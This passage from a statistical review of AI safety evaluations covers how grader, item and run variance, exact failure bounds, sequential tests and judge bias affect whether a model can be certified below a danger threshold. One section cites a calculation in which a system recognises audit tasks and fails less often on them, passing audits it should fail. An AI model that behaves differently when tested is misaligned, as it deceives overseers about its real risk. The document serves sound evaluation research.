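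Another response is to check the regression against the data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating scores from the prior before the analysis, to check that they are plausible, and comparing how well different regressions predict. They compared regressions on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, where a model's attempts at a task usually all passed or all failed. A regression that allowed extra variation in success rates predicted these results better than a standard one. *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) proposes a formal test that also covers regressions in which an effect differs between groups, for example when one feature of the responses affects some graders' scores more than others'.

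These checks are better at detecting a poor fit across hundreds of items than at detecting a single unusual model. With a spread of 0.08 between models, the new model's observed 0.44 is only 1.6 standard deviations above the earlier average, after allowing for sampling error. Few analysts would reject the regression over that result, yet pooling the new model with the earlier ones changes the decision about whether its score is below the threshold.

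The strongest reply is to leave the tested model's mean out of the pooling. The analyst treats $\beta_m$ as fixed for that model and keeps the random effects for items and graders. The regression can still use earlier results to estimate item difficulty and grader severity, but it no longer pulls the model's score towards those of other models. Hull and Kolesár similarly advise that shrinkage is useful for decisions about many teachers at once, but that ordinary regression is enough to estimate a particular teacher's effect.

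When a model with a separate mean refuses every dangerous request, its best-fitting log-odds are minus infinity, and the analyst needs a prior or a penalty to get a finite answer. The biology study switched to a penalised regression when all the outcomes for a question were the same. When the success rate is near zero, a prior that looks weak can change the result substantially. Luettgau and colleagues use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the overall log-odds, which is centred on a success rate of 50%. Applied directly to a model with no successes on 100 single-run items, and without item effects, that prior gives an upper bound of about 0.064, compared with 0.030 for the exact binomial bound, which needs no prior.

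## The view that a threshold can be certified without variance components

The exact binomial bound needs no prior, and it needs no variance components either if every score comes from a new item, a new run and a new grader, each drawn at random. No two scores then share an item or a grader, so a severe grader lowers only one score. The scores are therefore independent, and they have the same distribution because they are all drawn in the same way. The bound holds for such scores however much items and graders differ.

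In the invented example, a single score has a variance of 0.1027, the sum of all five components. The average of 100 fresh scores would have a standard error of √(0.1027/100), or 0.032. If that average were again 0.44, the upper bound would be 0.493 and the verdict would be "below". The original design gives an upper bound of 0.503 with nine times as many scores. The assessor would not need to know the five components, because the spread of the 100 scores estimates their sum directly, with 99 degrees of freedom. However, the 100 scores would have to come from 100 graders.

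These figures still rely on the normal approximation. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality avoids it. The probability that the true score exceeds the average of $n$ fresh scores by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The bound allows for the largest variance such scores could have, so it requires more data. To rule out a true score of 0.50 after observing 0.44, the assessor would need 417 fresh scores.

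Yes-or-no scores allow an exact bound. Count a response as a failure if it gives dangerous help. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, with $k$ less than $n$, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound is the failure rate $U$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}U^j(1-U)^{n-j}=0.05$$

At this rate, a result as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes the bound as the largest error rate consistent with the result. The equation does not include variance components because a yes-or-no score with average $p$ always has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and the components only divide up that total. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the matching lower limit for success rates at every sample size and notes that this limit is slightly cautious because counts are whole numbers. For 132 failures in 300 trials, a rate of 0.44, the upper bound is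 0.489.

### The zero-failure bound

When there are no failures, only the first term of the sum remains:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, $U$ is 0.994%, or about 1%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026) gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the smallest numbers of clean trials that bring the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively.

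A model whose true failure rate is below the threshold can still have a low chance of passing such a test. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, would complete 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. An assessor can calculate these chances before the evaluation and choose a larger sample that allows a few failures.

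Kaur compared eight published test suites with these requirements, assuming independent prompts. Seven had enough prompts to support a 1% bound after a clean result, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, was too small for 0.1%. Kaur also points out that a clean result limits the failure rate only for the kind of prompts tested, and that applying it to other requests requires an assumption connecting the two.

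### What reused items and graders do to the bound

Suppose the assessor runs each of 300 items three times and counts 900 trials. If the scores from two runs of the same item correlate at 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. The effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average, is 900/2.2, or about 409. A correlation of 0.6 is near the low end of the range that Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems.

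With no failures, a bound based on 900 trials would be 0.33%, and one based on 409 would be 0.73%. Kaur warns against the second calculation as well, because the design effect is an approximation for variances and the exact bound needs a whole number of independent trials. Also, if all 900 scores are zero, they contain no information about the correlation, so the assessor would have to take the 0.6 from another evaluation and would still be relying on a variance component.

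A safer method is to count each item once, as a failure if any of its runs fails. The 300 items are independent, so if none fails, the upper bound on the share of items with any failure in three runs is about 1%. The failure rate of single responses cannot be higher than that share. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast cancer screening, similarly combines all the images from one examination into a single outcome before applying the exact bound.

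Which rate the report gives also matters. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. The card reports a response more harmful than a reference refusal for 4 of the prompts. That count supports a bound on the share of prompts with such a response, but users receive single responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

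Reusing graders reduces precision more because each grader affects so many scores. Suppose the assessor in the example collected 900 fresh items with one run each, but divided the responses equally among three graders. Two scores from the same grader would have a correlation of 0.0027/0.1027, or about 0.026. But with 300 scores per grader, the design effect would be 8.9, so the 900 scores would give about as much precision as 102 independent ones. Even with unlimited items, three graders could not give more precision than about 114 independent scores.

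Asking a language model to grade the same responses again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones.

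### Two proposals for certificates

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a regulatory claim based on the exact bound. The developer declares a fixed configuration of the system, including its model version, prompts and tools, and the mix of contexts in which people will use it. The claim is that the failure rate over that mix is below a threshold. A fresh audit tests the claim, and monitoring continues for a stated number of tasks. The claim lapses at the end of that period, or earlier if the monitor raises an alarm or the configuration changes. With a 5% threshold and 97.5% confidence, an audit of 400 trials allows at most 11 failures.

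The audit fails if the system can detect that it is being tested. deVadoss calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 6% would pass 74% of audits if it recognised every audit task and failed 60% less often on those tasks, compared with 0.2% if it could not recognise them. The proposed remedy is to audit a random sample of real use, which the auditor selects in advance and keeps secret until afterwards. This works for a system already in use, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has no real use to sample yet.

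The claim also depends on correct grading, and deVadoss leaves grader error out of the studies. If the graders, fresh or not, missed half of all failures, a system with a failure rate of 6% would look like one with 3% and would pass in about 46% of audits.

An average over the declared mix can also hide a dangerous context. In one of deVadoss's calculations, the system fails 15% of the time in a context that makes up 1% of use, and 2% of the time elsewhere. It has an 85% chance of passing the 400-trial audit. Certifying that context separately would take 312 trials within it, or 31,200 in all if the auditor sampled contexts in proportion to their use. Later monitoring is better at catching large changes than small ones. The monitor raised an alarm after an average of 55 tasks when the simulated failure rate rose from 2% to 20%, but it missed a rise to 8% in more than half of the simulations.

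*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate modelled on aviation safety. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of input variations, such as glare on a camera lens. The certificate states that random variations within that range cause failures no more often than the authority allows. To test this, the developer varies many inputs at random and records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer. The developer then calculates each input's probability of failure from a fitted normal distribution and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the average over inputs.

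Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the required sample in advance, but give no figure for their example, a failure probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, even if every sampled input had an estimated failure probability of zero. The zero-failure bound would require about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives 3 billion for 95% confidence. None of these sample sizes is feasible when people must grade a language model's responses.

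This certificate requires the confidence scores to be normally distributed, if necessary after a transformation. Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often are not when the variations are typing errors. In one such test the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer applies. They also exclude deliberate attacks, which are a central concern in evaluations of dangerous help. Their main example, an automatic braking system, illustrates the procedure but includes no test results from a real system.

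### Tests that remain valid when testing stops early

Fresh trials are expensive, so an assessor will want to stop as soon as the result is clear and continue if it is not. But the exact bound is valid only if the assessor chose the sample size in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1% and the assessor plans 299 trials. The chance of seeing no failures, and so of wrongly concluding "below", is 5%. If there is one failure, the assessor might continue to 473 trials, where one failure in total still gives a bound below 1%. Allowing that extension raises the chance of a wrong verdict to 7.6%. Allowing a second extension, to 628 trials with two failures, raises it to 9.3%.

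Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, review methods that avoid this problem, and explain them through betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the failure rate is 0.2% rather than 1%. Each clean trial multiplies the gambler's money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. Each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

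$$0.99 \times \frac{0.998}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 1$$

The game is then fair, and if the true rate is higher than 1%, the gambler loses on average. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount in such a game to at most 1 in 20, as long as the gambler's money can never become negative. The assessor can therefore check after every trial and declare the rate below 1% once the gambler has 20 dollars. The chance of wrongly declaring the rate below 1% is at most 5%, however long testing continues.

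This flexibility requires extra trials. A run with no failures reaches 20 dollars after 373 trials instead of 299, and each failure adds about 200. With one failure, the assessor would need 574 trials, compared with 473 for a test planned from the start to allow one failure. The assessor must also choose each bet before seeing the trial's result.

In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) construct an interval for the average score after each observation. The probability that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 95%, so the assessor may stop at any point and for any reason. One version stayed less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

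Sequential tests still need fresh draws. The betting argument requires that, if the true failure rate is at or above the threshold, the next trial's chance of failure is at least the threshold, whatever the earlier results were. If the same lenient grader scores every trial, the gambler can become rich because the grader misses failures.

### Whether fresh expert graders cost too much

Hiring a new chemist for every response would probably be expensive. The example needs only 100 fresh scores in place of 900, but each new expert has to be recruited, briefed and perhaps cleared to see dangerous material. An assessor could compromise by hiring a pool of graders and drawing one at random for each response, with repeats allowed. If the items are fresh too, the scores are independent draws from all the scores that the pool and the model could produce, so the exact bound holds for the pool's average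 judgment. With the example's grader component, the average severity of a pool of 30 would typically differ by about 0.01 from that of graders in general, compared with 0.03 for a pool of three. An assessor who makes a claim about all similar graders needs a variance component to allow for this difference.

Another way to save money is to have a language model grade every session and experts check a random sample. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the checked cases to correct for the cheap grader's errors, in a betting test that allows early stopping. The test bounds the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure not seen before, which is a narrower target than the overall failure rate. On records of coding agents, bringing that chance below 10% took an average of 896 reliable labels, compared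 with 3,045 without the cheap grader, but the number of sessions rose from 3,045 to 8,943. The method therefore saves money if expert labels cost much more than sessions. The saving is less certain for dangerous chemistry, because the labels treated as reliable in this experiment came from another language model.

Direct certification is therefore most practical when software can check the result, new items are easy to produce and the threshold is not much below 1%. A test of whether an agent deletes files it should not touch could meet all three conditions. An evaluation of help with weapons usually needs experts to write the items and grade the answers. If its threshold were one failure in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Skilled attackers who adapt their requests to the model's answers could find failures that a random sample would miss, but Kaur counts a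 campaign of such requests as one trial because each request depends on the ones before it.

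## Do the estimates hold when grader and item effects depend on the model?

A request that gets a refusal from most models may get detailed instructions from one of them, and a grader who is lenient in general may be severe with a model that writes tersely. These are interactions between the model under test and the items or graders. The score equation in the invented example has no separate terms for them because it describes a single model. For several models, indexed by $m$, it becomes

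$$Y_{mirg} = \mu_m + a_i + \alpha_{mi} + b_{r(mi)} + c_g + \gamma_{mg} + d_{mig} + e_{mirg}$$

The new terms are $\alpha_{mi}$, the part of item $i$'s effect that is specific to model $m$, and $\gamma_{mg}$, the extra leniency or severity that grader $g$ shows towards that model. They can make the standard error wrong, depending on whether the assessor estimates the variance components from the tested model's own scores, from one regression on many models, or from earlier models alone.

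### Components from the tested model's own scores

All 900 scores in the example come from the model under test. With only one model, $a_i$ and $\alpha_{mi}$ always occur together, so the item component of 0.040 is the variance of their sum. Similarly, the grader component of 0.0027 includes both general severity and severity towards this model.

The analyst cannot tell how much of the item or grader component is specific to the model, but can calculate the standard error without knowing this. A new set of items would change both the general and the model-specific parts of the item effects, and a new set of graders would do the same for the grader effects. The formula for the standard error of 0.038 is therefore valid for this model however strong the interactions are.

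The drawback of using only one model's scores is that the estimates are imprecise. With three graders, the grader component has only two degrees of freedom, so its confidence interval ran from 0.0006 to 0.11. Analysts are tempted to include other models' scores because they could narrow this interval.

### One regression without interaction terms

Suppose that 0.015 of the item component of 0.040 is specific to the tested model. An analyst fits one regression to many models' scores, with an effect for each item and each grader but no interactions with the model. This regression attributes only 0.025 to items. The other 0.015 goes into the residual, which the formula for the variance of the average divides by 900. The item part of the squared error becomes

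$$\frac{0.025}{100} + \frac{0.015}{900} \approx 0.00027 \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{0.040}{100} = 0.00040$$

The regression treats the 0.015 as independent noise in each of the 900 scores, so it divides it by 900, although the model has only 100 item interactions to average over. If the other terms stay the same, the upper bound with the normal factor falls from 0.503 to 0.4998, and the verdict changes to "below". If the regression also has an effect for each response, that effect absorbs most of the 0.015, the divisor is 300, and the bound is 0.501. The verdict therefore depends on whether the regression includes a response effect, which few readers of a safety report would check.

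Omitting the interaction between models and graders understates the squared error more, relative to the interaction's size, because the interaction's variance should be divided by 3. If 0.0010 of the 0.0027 grader component is specific to the model, the additive regression lowers the grader part of the squared error from 0.00090 to 0.00057 and the upper bound to 0.495.

The analyst can avoid both errors by adding the model-by-item and model-by-grader interactions to the regression and dividing their variances by the number of items and the number of graders, respectively. This again needs repeated runs of each item. Most such regressions still assume that each interaction has the same variance for every model.

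### Components that differ in size between models

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by estimating the components separately for five models. Each model responded ten times to each of the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. The same five models then graded every answer on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model under test | Average score | Questions | Runs | Judges | Residual |
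|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 |

The question component is nearly four times as large for Qwen as for Claude. If the assessor in the invented example had borrowed the 0.040 from a model like Claude, and the new model varied as much as Qwen, the true item component would be about 0.156 and the correct upper bound would be 0.524 instead of 0.503. Borrowing from a model like Qwen to assess one like Claude would make the bound too high and could stop a safe model from passing.

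Chance cannot explain the differences in the question components, since each is estimated from 80 questions. The largest judge component is 2.8 times the smallest, but with only five judges, a ratio that large could easily arise by chance if the judges were a sample from a wider population.

The scale's upper limit probably explains part of the pattern. The three strongest models average about 8.7 out of 10, so their scores have little room to vary upwards. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their equation does not account for the limits of the scale and can fit badly near its ends.

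For right-or-wrong scores, the average $p$ exactly determines the variance of a single score. The variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at an average of 0.50, 0.09 at 0.10 and about 0.02 at 0.02. A standard error borrowed from earlier models is therefore too small when those models were safe and the new one is close to the threshold. Suppose earlier models helped with 10% of requests in an evaluation of 100 items with one run each, which gives a standard error of 0.030. If the new model helps with 44 of the 100 requests, the borrowed standard error gives an upper bound of 0.489 and the verdict "below". The new model's own standard error is 0.050, which gives an upper bound of 0.522, too high for that verdict.

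A generalized linear mixed model handles this part of the problem, because a fixed spread between items on the log-odds scale produces more variance when scores are near 50% than when they are near zero. But the spread on that scale can also differ between AI models, as Zhou and colleagues' wide range of intraclass correlations suggests.

According to Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, professional standards in educational testing require testers to report standard errors at several score levels unless there is evidence that the error is constant. Gui extended this idea from score levels to kinds of response. Twenty-four versions of an automated scoring system marked essays by learners of English, and Gui sorted the essays by how unpredictable their wording was. The dependability coefficient was 0.88 for the most predictable third, 0.87 for the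 middle third and 0.84 for the least predictable. Error variance, relative to the variance between essays, was therefore about 40% larger in the least predictable third than in the most predictable. For a threshold decision, the standard error matters most for models that score near the threshold.

### How much graders' severity depends on the model

Anand measures the interaction between models and graders in the most detail. The study covers 42 systems, consisting of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The systems answered items from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a fourth set, which Anand selected because systems scored very differently on it. Nine language models then graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The analysis uses about 350,000 judgments.

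With $s$ for system and $j$ for judge, the error variance of a system's score relative to other systems is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of times each judge grades an answer. A judge has one general attitude to a given system, which affects all of that system's answers. Adding items therefore does not average it out, and $\sigma^2_{sj}$ has only the number of judges as its divisor. With one judge and unlimited items, the other three terms vanish. The reliability, which is the share of variance between the systems' average scores that reflects real differences, then reaches a ceiling of

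$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

The table gives the ceilings for the full panel and for six current models.

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Items selected by Anand | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

Anand added the other three judges to explore how judges vary: a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a copy of a panel member run through a different provider. Nobody would choose such a panel for a real evaluation, so Anand treats the six-judge figures as the main result. On MT-Bench, a ceiling of 0.600 means the interaction is two thirds as large as the variance between systems, and 0.798 means it is a quarter as large. Every panel has a ceiling, but its value depends heavily on which judges the evaluator includes.

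Anand reports that with the nine-judge panel and 30 MT-Bench items, a reliability of 0.8 would take 25 judges. That number is high because 30 items are so few that even unlimited judges would reach only about 0.82. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, Anand's variance components imply that five judges would be enough. More items therefore help, although they cannot remove the interaction.

Better grading instructions also helped. Anand graded the same MT-Bench prompts with a general rubric and with the benchmark's own instructions, which have a wider scale and include reference answers for some categories. On matched systems, items and judges, the benchmark's instructions raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed at 30 items from 18 to 3.

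The study also shows how easily an evaluation can miss a variance component. At first, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were stored copies of earlier ones, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand discovered this from the responses' identifiers.

### What this interaction does to a threshold decision

A reliability coefficient describes how well an evaluation separates systems, so an assessor cannot use it directly in an upper bound. The assessor can use the interaction variance once it is on the right scale. Anand reports the smallest difference between two systems that one judge could detect with unlimited items, which ranges from 0.40 to 1.09 points across the item sets with nine judges. This difference is 2.77 times the standard deviation of the interaction, so the standard deviation is 0.14 to 0.39 points out of 5, or about 0.03 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

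The standard deviation between graders in the invented example is 0.05, which includes both general severity and the interaction. If Anand's judges are representative, a large part of the 0.0027 could be specific to the tested model. An assessor who borrowed 0.0027 as an estimate of general severity alone would have to add between 0.0008 and 0.0062 for the interaction. With three graders and the normal factor, this would raise the upper bound from 0.503 to between 0.508 and 0.538.

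The interaction also weakens the case for using a reference model's score as the threshold. The graders' general severity cancels between the two models, but each model's interaction with each grader does not. On MT-Bench, Anand's results for nine judges imply an interaction variance of about 0.0012 on a scale from 0 to 1. With three graders, two models would contribute 2 × 0.0012/3 = 0.0008 to the variance of the difference. The whole grader term in the example is 0.0009, so comparison with a reference model would reduce the variance very little. The comparison reduces grader variance only if less than half of the grader component is specific to the model.

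Anand also had judges choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 items, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. For the 11 systems with complete data, the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, and it stayed between 0.954 and 0.974 when the oldest models were excluded. Anand concludes that the low ceilings are specific to rubric scoring and are not a general property of language-model judges.

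This helps rankings more than thresholds. The ceiling rose mainly because the systems' win rates differed far more than their rubric scores did. The interaction had a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points of win rate in the pairwise test and about 3.4% of the scale on MT-Bench with the rubric, though the comparison is rough because a win rate and a rubric score measure different things. A threshold stated as a win rate would therefore have a similar error from the interaction. Each pair of answers would also need to be graded in both orders, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and up to 25 points more often in the worst case.

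Replacing the language-model judges with people would not necessarily help. On SummEval, an older set of article summaries, Anand found that the ratio of the interaction to the variance between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for language-model judges, 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. These figures come from one quality rating on one dated task, so they are weak evidence of how chemists would grade dangerous help.

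### Interactions in safety benchmarks

Anand's items test general conversation and instruction following. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) looked for similar interactions in safety scores. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, on social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The models answered both directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work into several steps or calls. The study has 60,112 scored responses.

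The interaction between model and benchmark explained 1.9% of the variance in single scores, slightly more than the 1.5% explained by overall differences between models. Both shares look small because single right-or-wrong scores are noisy. When Gringras analysed the average scores of the five models with complete data, the interaction made up 58.8% of the random variance. The reliability of an overall safety score was 0.251, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so five models are too few to tell whether such a score is useless or very good.

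The clearest evidence comes from individual effects, which can differ between models even in direction. One scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and merges the answers. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points. The average change across models was only 0.4 points, so an assessor who applied that average to either model would have been badly wrong.

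A benchmark affects the variance of a score as a large group of related items does, so clustered standard errors computed from the model's own scores account for this interaction. These standard errors would be unreliable if an evaluation of dangerous help covered only four topics.

The effect of question format can also depend on the model. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, in five question formats. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. In simulated data with no format effect, that share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases. Hung had to drop three models that gave too few usable answers, and the formats produced different kinds of score that needed rescaling. The result still suggests caution about assuming that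 wording effects measured on one model apply to another.

### Graders that favour their own family

An interaction biases the score when its direction is predictable. If a developer grades its new model with one of its older models, and that grader consistently underrates the harm in answers written in its own style, the score is too low by the same amount every time the evaluation is repeated. Variance components cannot be used to detect this error because it is constant.

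Zhu and colleagues found signs of favouritism in their five judges. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support scored from 1 to 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own answers 0.41 points above the panel's average and every other model's answers below it. The 0.41 points are about a tenth of the scale's range. In the invented example, if one of the three graders had a bias of a tenth of the range, the average would shift by about 0.03, half of the 0.06 between the score and the threshold.

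These deviations are measured relative to the panel, so they do not prove favouritism. The panel also ranked Claude's answers first, and the other judges may have underrated them. In Anand's data, self-preference explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the interaction between systems and judges.

A judge's leniency in one evaluation also poorly predicts its leniency in another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

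A mixed panel of judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. Zhu and colleagues' CyclicJudge method uses a panel without having every judge grade every response. It sends each response to a single judge and rotates through the panel, so that every judge grades an equal share. The judges' average offsets from the panel then cancel, including offsets that apply only to the tested model. On MT-Bench, with five gradings per question, rotation lowered the variance of the score by 27% to 40% compared with choosing a judge at random for each response.

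In the invented example, each item's three runs would go to three different graders. This needs 300 gradings instead of 900. With the graders fixed, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{0.040}{100} + \frac{0.030}{300} + \frac{0.010}{300} + \frac{0.020}{300} = 0.00060$$

The standard error is 0.0245 and the upper bound is 0.480, almost the same as the 0.479 from three times as many gradings. If we treat the graders as a sample, their term of 0.0009 remains in the variance and the upper bound is 0.504.

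Rotation recovers the panel's average, but that average can be wrong if all the judges share a bias. Anand found that length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks, which suggests that the judges generally reward longer answers. Adding judges does little to correct a shared bias. On SummEval, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the human experts' ranking (where 1 is perfect) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

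### Correcting the score with human labels

To detect a shared bias, the assessor needs some trusted scores for the tested model's own responses. Anchor responses written by other models are not enough, because a grader may treat the new model differently. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends prediction-powered inference, a method that combines many cheap scores with a small random sample of human ones. In its simplest form, the corrected score is

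$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{f}_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar{h} - \bar{f}\right)_{\text{labelled}}$$

Here $\bar{f}_{\text{all}}$ is the automated graders' average over all responses. The term in brackets is the difference between the human average $\bar{h}$ and the graders' average $\bar{f}$ on the responses that people also scored. If those responses are a random sample, the difference estimates the graders' total error on this model, and the assessor does not need to know whether that error comes from general severity, an interaction or favouritism. A refined version gives the automated scores less weight when they predict the human ones poorly.

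Suppose that the example's three graders are language models, and that experts score one random response to each of 50 random items. The differences between the experts' scores and the panel's have a standard deviation of 0.20. If the experts score 0.06 higher on average, the corrected score is 0.50 and the verdict clearly cannot be "below". If they agree with the panel on average, the score stays at 0.44 and the standard error becomes

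$$\sqrt{0.000556 + \frac{0.20^2}{50}} = 0.037$$

This treats the two sources of error as independent. The term for sampling graders drops out, because the labels measure this panel's error directly. The upper bound is 0.501, so the assessor still cannot declare the score below the threshold. With 50 more labels, covering all 100 items, the bound would be 0.491 and the assessor could do so, provided the experts agree with one another well enough to serve as the standard.

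Arawjo shows that an assessor cannot safely skip the correction just because the graders agree closely with people, even on measures of absolute agreement, which penalise a grader for scoring too high or too low. In a constructed example, a judge that favoured long answers compared two versions of a feedback tool, one of which wrote more briefly. The judge's agreement with human scores was 0.83, but it found almost no difference between the versions, scoring the brief one 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the brief one was 1.43 points ahead, close to the true gain of 1.5 that Arawjo had built into the data. The judge's bias differed between the two versions, just as a grader's bias can differ between models.

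In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias looks like a real difference when a judge has little random noise.

The gain from the automated scores depends on their squared correlation with human scores, $\rho^2$. If people label $n$ of $N$ independent responses, the result is about as precise as

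$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{N}\right)}$$

human labels alone. With 100 labels among 300 responses and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, that is about 136 labels. Arawjo considers 0.4 the lowest value that makes an automated judge worthwhile, and advises against using one below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each condition, which here means each model under test, and sets 15 as the minimum. The analyst must not adjust the judge's instructions after looking at the labelled responses, because the correction would then underestimate the judge's errors.

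Thirty labels are too few when the threshold is close to zero. If 2% of a model's responses contain dangerous help, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none. The experts and the graders would then probably agree on every response, even if the graders miss half of the dangerous ones. Arawjo warns that the method treats complete agreement as proof that the graders are perfect. One suggested safeguard adds two artificial labels per condition, with one small grader error in each direction. This widens the interval but does not find the missed cases. The assessor therefore needs either far more labels or a sample that oversamples suspicious responses and reweights them.

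### Repeating the same design on successive models

To find out whether variance components carry over from one model to the next, researchers would need to evaluate a series of models in the same way. Each new model would answer the same items several times. The same graders would score every response, which would require storing copies of any language models used as graders. Experts would label a random sample of the responses.

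A series like this would measure the interactions much better than one evaluation can. Ten models and six graders give 45 degrees of freedom for the interaction between models and graders. The mean square for this interaction would have a standard deviation of about 21% of its expected value, compared with 100% for the grader mean square in the example. The expert labels would also show whether the panel's average error drifts as models change. With 100 labels per model and the spread assumed above, the correction for each model would have a standard error of 0.02, small enough to detect a drift of five or six points.

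The decisive test would be to predict each new model's variance components from those of earlier models before its evaluation, then compare the predictions with estimates from its own scores. If the differences were no larger than sampling error explains, assessors could use the predicted components and spend less on repeated runs and graders. If the components kept changing with capability or with the score, each model would need its own estimates.

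Existing data suggest that the estimates will change. When Anand kept only the ten newest models, the share of variance between systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench and from 16.6% to 1.9% on the specially selected items, partly because those models are similar in ability. None of Anand's item sets measures dangerous capabilities. A developer that tests every release could collect the missing data at modest extra cost, as long as it kept the items secret. Otherwise, newer models might have seen the items in training, and the resulting change in scores would look like an interaction between models and items.

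## How should uncertainty decide between below and not below?

Even an assessor who trusts the estimated components still has to turn an observed average of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.038 into a verdict. The usual rules set an acceptance limit $A$ and declare the model below the threshold if its average is below $A$. If the true score is $\mu$ and the average is normally distributed, the chance of a "below" verdict is

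$$P(\text{below}) = \Phi\left(\frac{A-\mu}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose for now that the graders count as a sample and that the standard error is known.

### Plain comparison

The simplest rule sets the limit at the threshold, so the verdict for a score of 0.44 against a threshold of 0.50 is "below". Under this rule, a model whose true score is exactly 0.50 has a probability of $\Phi(0)$, or one half, of receiving a "below" verdict. A larger evaluation does not reduce this probability, because the numerator in the formula is zero whatever the standard error.

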